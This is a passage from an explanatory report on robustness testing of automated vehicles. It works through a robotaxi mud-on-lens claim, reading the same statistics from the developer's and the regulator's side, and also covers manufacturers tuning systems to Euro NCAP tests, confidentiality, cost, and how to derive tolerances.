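| Simulator evidence | 60 track runs with a dummy, half of them with real mud on the lens. The simulator overstated the gap by up to 0.25 meters, so the tester subtracts 0.25 meters from every simulated gap |

The tester draws the speeds and distances at random, in proportion to how often they occur in the city, and gets these results:

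| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Gap under 1.0 meter | 6 of 3,000 (0.2%) | 24 of 3,000 (0.8%) |
| Contact with the pedestrian | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 |
| Needless emergency stops | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |

The system met every tolerance. The car kept the required gap in 99.2% of encounters with a dirty lens and 99.8% with a clean one, so its robustness ratio is 0.994. At 95% confidence, the true share of dirty-lens encounters with too small a gap is at most about 1.1%, below the limit of 1.5%. The increase over the clean lens is 0.6 percentage points, and still under 1 point after allowing for chance. The developer thinks mud barely affects the system and wants to release it.

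A regulator can read the same results as a warning. With mud on the lenses, the car came too close in 1 of 125 encounters instead of 1 of 500, and it made needless emergency stops ten times as often. It made no contact in 3,000 runs, but that only rules out contact rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the fleet met 1,000 such pedestrians a day with dirty lenses, the results would be consistent with it hitting almost one person a day.

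The regulator could also question whether random patterns are enough. The worst patch of mud may hide the exact spot where pedestrians first appear, and 3,000 random patterns might not include it. Searching for the worst pattern would address this concern, but it wouldn't show how often such mud occurs. The track evidence is also limited, because thirty runs with real mud show only, at 95% confidence, that the simulator's error exceeds 0.25 meters in fewer than 10% of similar cases.

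The developer and the regulator now agree on what "robust" means in this case, though they still disagree about releasing the car. The regulator can ask for more runs or for a search among mud patterns. The developer can offer to make the car slow to 30 km/h whenever it detects mud, but that would require a new claim because the car's behavior would change. Neither can apply the results to night driving, software 4.3 or mud that also covers the lidar.

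The proposals above could help fill in most of the first table, but none would supply the 1.5%. A driving standard like the one Tamponi and colleagues want would list the mud, a shared database would supply the crossing, and ISO/PAS 34506 would help the developer organize the simulator evidence. Once the claim is complete, the developer could use it in its safety case under UN Regulation No. 185.

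### Tuning to the test

If everyone agrees on one assessment, companies can design their systems to pass it. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*, Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP says some manufacturers have already tuned their driver assistance systems to do well in its tests instead of in real traffic, while others have taken a more thorough approach.

Random selection makes this harder but not impossible. Euro NCAP publishes the sizes of the changes in *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). Six of the scenarios with crossing pedestrians or cyclists share the same four track-tested layers. Suppose a car copes with three of the layers but fails whenever the other road user's heading changes. If Euro NCAP draws one of the four at random for each of the six scenarios, there is an 18% chance that it never draws the heading layer. The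 penalty for getting caught is also small, because ten layers share about 10% of the score, so each is worth roughly 1%.

Assessors can test more variations in simulation, where each one takes minutes instead of a day at a test track. For the robotaxi, the regulator could generate its own mud patterns after the developer had submitted the software. The developer might still have trained the system on thousands of muddy images, but that would be a legitimate improvement if the car also handled patterns that were not in its training data. To check this, the regulator could add a few runs with a different disturbance, such as wet leaves on the lens.

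### Confidentiality and cost

Companies have reasons to keep test results private. Rivals could use a published failure rate in their advertising, and a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker. Euro NCAP therefore accepts other kinds of evidence when a manufacturer won't give exact figures. This keeps manufacturers in the program, but it prevents outsiders from comparing their cars.

The robotaxi claim reveals less than companies may fear. It has to include the failure rates to be useful, but it doesn't disclose the network's parameters, its training data or how the software detects mud. If the developer refused to publish the rates, an independent auditor could examine the full results and publish only whether the system had met each tolerance. Owotogbe and colleagues would require the auditor to say what the company had withheld and how this limits the conclusion.

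The cost of testing is a more immediate complaint. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* says robustness testing is a major change in the economics of validation, and that more scenarios put growing demands on track time and engineers. AB Dynamics sells test equipment, so it benefits if carmakers believe they need more of it. But the increase from 4 cases to as many as 77 in a single scenario makes the complaint plausible.

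Improving a car so that it passes may cost less. Perez and colleagues expect manufacturers to meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, which they pay for once, instead of fitting better sensors to every car. They tested only one camera and one radar on a test track, and didn't test rain, fog or unusual clothing. The camera's poor results at night suggest that software adjustments won't always be enough.

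For the robotaxi, 12,000 simulated runs at three minutes each would take 25 days on one machine or six hours on a hundred. The 60 track runs need a test track, a dummy, real mud and staff, and probably cost more than all the computing. The developer can reuse the track results for the next software version if the sensors and the simulator haven't changed. Several practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted auditors to repeat an assessment only after changes that could affect its conclusion. But developers shouldn't decide by themselves that an update is harmless, and the simulated runs are cheap enough to repeat for every release.

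### Thresholds that no evidence fixes

No experiment showed that Euro NCAP's entry condition should be 50% or that robustness layers should count for 10% of the score. Palao and colleagues describe the low weight as part of a gradual introduction. The robotaxi's 1.0-meter gap and 1.5% limit are equally open to challenge.

People can also trust a precise threshold too much. Schnitzer and colleagues warn about fixed limits for a single component, because its effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. For example, a camera network might meet a limit of 1% missed pedestrians and still miss the same person in every frame until it was too late to brake. Here too, they want a mixed team of experts to assess the evidence and document its reasons. The assessment still depends on the team's judgment, but others can criticize it.

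Developers and regulators can at least derive a tolerance from assumptions that others can check. Suppose a regulator accepts contact in 1 of every 100,000 pedestrian encounters overall, and allows dirty lenses to cause half of that. If lenses are dirty in 1% of encounters, the tolerance for a dirty lens is

(0.5 × 1/100,000) / 0.01 = 1/2,000.

To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 6,000 dirty-lens runs without contact, twice as many as in the claim. The regulator can check the 1% figure by inspecting cars in service. If inspections found dirty lenses in 5% of encounters, the tolerance would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the developer would need about 30,000 runs. The regulator can also compare the overall limit with how often careful human drivers hit pedestrians, but it still has to decide whether matching those drivers is good enough, and how much of the permitted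 risk to assign to mud instead of fog or broken sensors.
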